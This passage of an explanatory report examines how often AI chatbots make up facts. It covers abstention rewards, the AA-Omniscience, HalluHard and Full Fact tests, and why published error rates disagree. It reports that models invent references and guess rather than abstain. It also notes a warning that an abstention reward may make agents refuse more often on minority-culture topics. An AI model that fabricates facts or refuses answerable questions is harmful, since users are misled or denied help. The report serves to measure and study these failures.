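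| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

Without a reward for abstaining, the agent almost never abstained, although it was wrong on more than four questions in ten. Adjusting the reward to the question, with γ at 0.2, cut wrong answers by over a third and lowered the share of right ones by about two points. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers as the adjusted one but lowered the share of right ones by six points.

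Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it does best on their combined score, which balances the share of all questions answered correctly against the share of given answers that are correct. If each wrong answer instead subtracts a point, γ = 0.2 scores 25.0, the more cautious γ = 1 scores 29.9, and the fixed reward of 0.6 scores 29.7. The advantage of the adjusted reward therefore almost disappears when wrong answers lose points.

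The adjusted reward was more clearly useful for agents that had not first learned from examples. Even a fixed reward of 0.05 made these agents abstain on 99.9% of questions. With the adjusted reward and γ at 0.2, such an agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had worked well for maths but was unreliable here. When these questions made up 30% of the data, agents that had learned from examples abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions, compared with 52.2% for agents that had not.

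These results come from one small model that searched one encyclopedia for short answers. Larger agents that search the open web may find the evidence more often, but they also encounter more pages that only look relevant. Zhang and colleagues warn that their agent may refuse more often on subjects that its training text covers poorly, such as minority cultures, because the reward for abstaining is highest where the model has been weakest. People who ask about those subjects would then get fewer answers.

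## How often current chatbots still make up facts

Many current chatbots combine several of these remedies. They reason before answering and can search the web, and their developers also try to train them to abstain. They still make up facts. Published error rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 80%, mostly because tests differ in what they ask and what they count. An error rate therefore means little without the date, the model, whether search was on, and what it is a percentage of.

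### Questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of short factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Models get no search engine or other tools, so the test measures what they remember and whether they abstain when they don't know. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

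A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Besides accuracy, the test reports two figures:

- **Net score:** accuracy minus the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- **Hallucination rate:** wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly, or wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

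In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The gap between those figures means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each, so they were wrong on at most 4% of all questions. They must also have answered far fewer correctly than Fable 5.2, which took the top three places for net score at different settings. With so few errors, either Gemini model would have made the top three if its accuracy had been above about 66%.

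Which model is better depends on how harmful errors are. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 43, and a Gemini 4 model would beat it by answering half of the questions correctly.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and abstains on nearly all the other questions.

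Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "1 minus the hallucination rate" a weight of 5%. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest earns 11 points out of a possible 15. If it guessed on the rest and got a tenth of them right, it would earn 6.4. So at least one prominent ranking now rewards abstaining, unlike most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed.

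### Comparing one date with another

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score only slightly above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44 on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, which raised scores slightly across the updated tests, but that can't explain a gain of this size.

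Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind Astra in September. It had the highest accuracy, 67%, and was wrong on about 24% of the questions. Astra's accuracy was no higher than 65%, so its lead must have come from giving fewer wrong answers.

The current figures come from a new set of 3,000 questions, which replaced the original 6,000 in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions, so Fable 5.2's 67 and Fable 5.1's 43 are not on the same scale. But the new questions are unlikely to account for the 24-point rise, because most models score lower on them.

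### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model replies to the same conversations, and OpenAI measures how often its reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings.

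This sample concentrates on conversations that are prone to hallucination, so OpenAI warns that the sample's error rates are much higher than those in everyday use. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most harmful.

The sample can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over an older one. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, and their errors are unrelated. If a developer collects only the conversations in which the older model made errors, the newer model will make errors in just 10% of them, although it is no more accurate overall. The effect is smaller for real models because they share many of their errors. But if GPT-5.6 Sol produced some of the flagged errors, the comparison with Astra is biased against Sol.

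The size of a measured improvement also depends on the sample. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI says the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Readers can't work out the error rates from these figures, because a drop from 40% to 25% and a drop from 4% to 2.5% are both reductions of 37.5%.

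The rates are far lower for prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, a model from late 2025. In the same test, about 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher mainly because a reply contains many claims.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a widely seen figure of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark seems to test what the chatbot says about itself, such as which tools it has, rather than what it says about the world. The accompanying text says that Astra is three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores.

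The figure was also unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figure in the September 3 announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% after a few hours and was back to 4.2% by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's whole score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of this test, not even the number of questions.

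### Long replies with citations

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, tests longer conversations on harder subjects. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The chatbot must cite a source for every factual claim.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims from every reply. An automatic judge searched the web, opened the cited sources in full, including PDFs, and checked whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a reply cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", while the paper requires answers that don't change over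 time.

Programming replies seldom cite anything, so the judge checked them for packages, functions and options that don't exist. The programming column in the next table gives the percentage of replies with at least one such error, while the columns for other fields give the percentage of claims with errors.

| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
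| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The two small increases, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, could easily be due to chance.

Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making replies match their sources. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's, partly because the models often could not open the PDFs they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias,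 which are easier to read and probably easier to summarise correctly.

A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates don't mean that 30% or more of the claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge is accurate enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but not to rank two models that are three points apart.

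Hallucinations became more common in later turns in the fields that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply came up again later, which fits the evidence that early errors spread. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. The test can't fully separate the effect of a reply's position from that of the question's difficulty, because the two change together.

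A side experiment used 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models often declined to answer questions about artworks or papers that did not exist, but guessed more often about real, little-known ones. This fits evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that recognising a name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer.

### The same question every day

All these tests average results over many questions, but a user who asks one question also needs to know whether the chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to test this. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then checked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They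 judged the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, or one UK nation's rules as applying to all four. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

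A chatbot's answer to the same question could change from one day to the next because of some randomness in choosing words, new search results or an unannounced update. A chatbot with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each day would be wrong on about 14 days out of 70, but a single check would probably find a correct answer. Chatbots answer each AA-Omniscience question once. That is enough for a stable average over 3,000 questions, but it doesn't show which answers would change if someone asked again.

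Full Fact's findings also depend less on how hallucination is defined. Bang and colleagues would not count an error caused by outdated training data as a hallucination, but the distinction matters little to someone who relies on the answer to claim a benefit.

### Why the tests disagree

Results for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, show how much these tests can differ. The figures below are for versions that reason before answering, except the LongFact figure, which is for the GPT-5 family in general. LongFact tests long answers about well-documented subjects.

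| Test | Search | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | Unclear | 1.1% | Claims that are wrong |
| The same prompts | Unclear | 7.3% | Replies with at least one major error |
| LongFact | Off | About 1% | Claims without support |
| SimpleQA | On | 4.9% | Questions without a correct answer |
| HalluHard | Off | 64.8% | Claims without support in the cited source, or faulty programming replies |
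| AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | Off | Roughly 80% or more | Questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer |

These results are compatible because the tests differ. Everyday prompts and LongFact mostly concern things that many web pages describe, while HalluHard and AA-Omniscience are designed to test specialised knowledge. In HalluHard, a particular source must also support each claim. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it can be high even for a model that is usually right.

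A model can do well on one hallucination test and badly on another. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both), compared with 48% for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On HalluHard without search, however, Haiku hallucinated in 79.5% of cases and Sonnet in 65.6%. Haiku seems to have less factual knowledge and to abstain more often. Abstaining helps on short questions, but a model has much less opportunity to abstain when asked for a long, cited reply.

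None of these percentages is a chatbot's overall error rate. The figures for ordinary prompts are probably the closest for everyday questions, though they come from the company that sells the product. HalluHard is more relevant to a lawyer or researcher who needs each citation to support its claim. OpenAI notes that it reports the best score across reasoning settings and that ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly from those in its tests.

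### What can be credited to a remedy

The effect of search is the easiest to isolate, because HalluHard ran the same models with and without it. Search must account for most of Opus 4.5's drop from 60% to 30%. GPT-5.2 improved less, which shows that the gain depends on how a model uses the search results.

Comparing the same model with different amounts of reasoning is also fairly clean, and the results are mixed. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. A model that reasons longer tends to write more detailed replies, which contain more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions hardly differed on average,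 at 76.8% and 75.8%.

Differences between successive releases are much harder to explain. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which it changed at once. Astra may know more, abstain more or make better use of what it knows. AA-Omniscience narrows this down a little, since rising accuracy points to better recall and a falling hallucination rate points to more abstention. The Gemini 4 models' 4% hallucination rate looks like the result of rewarding "I don't know" in training, but one can't tell from a low rate which training method produced it.

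The multi-step checks that researchers built around chatbots are the least tested in current products. None of these tests compares a current chatbot with and without a separate critic or a step that verifies its draft. A company may use such steps, and they may work well, but the finished system's score does not show how much they contribute.
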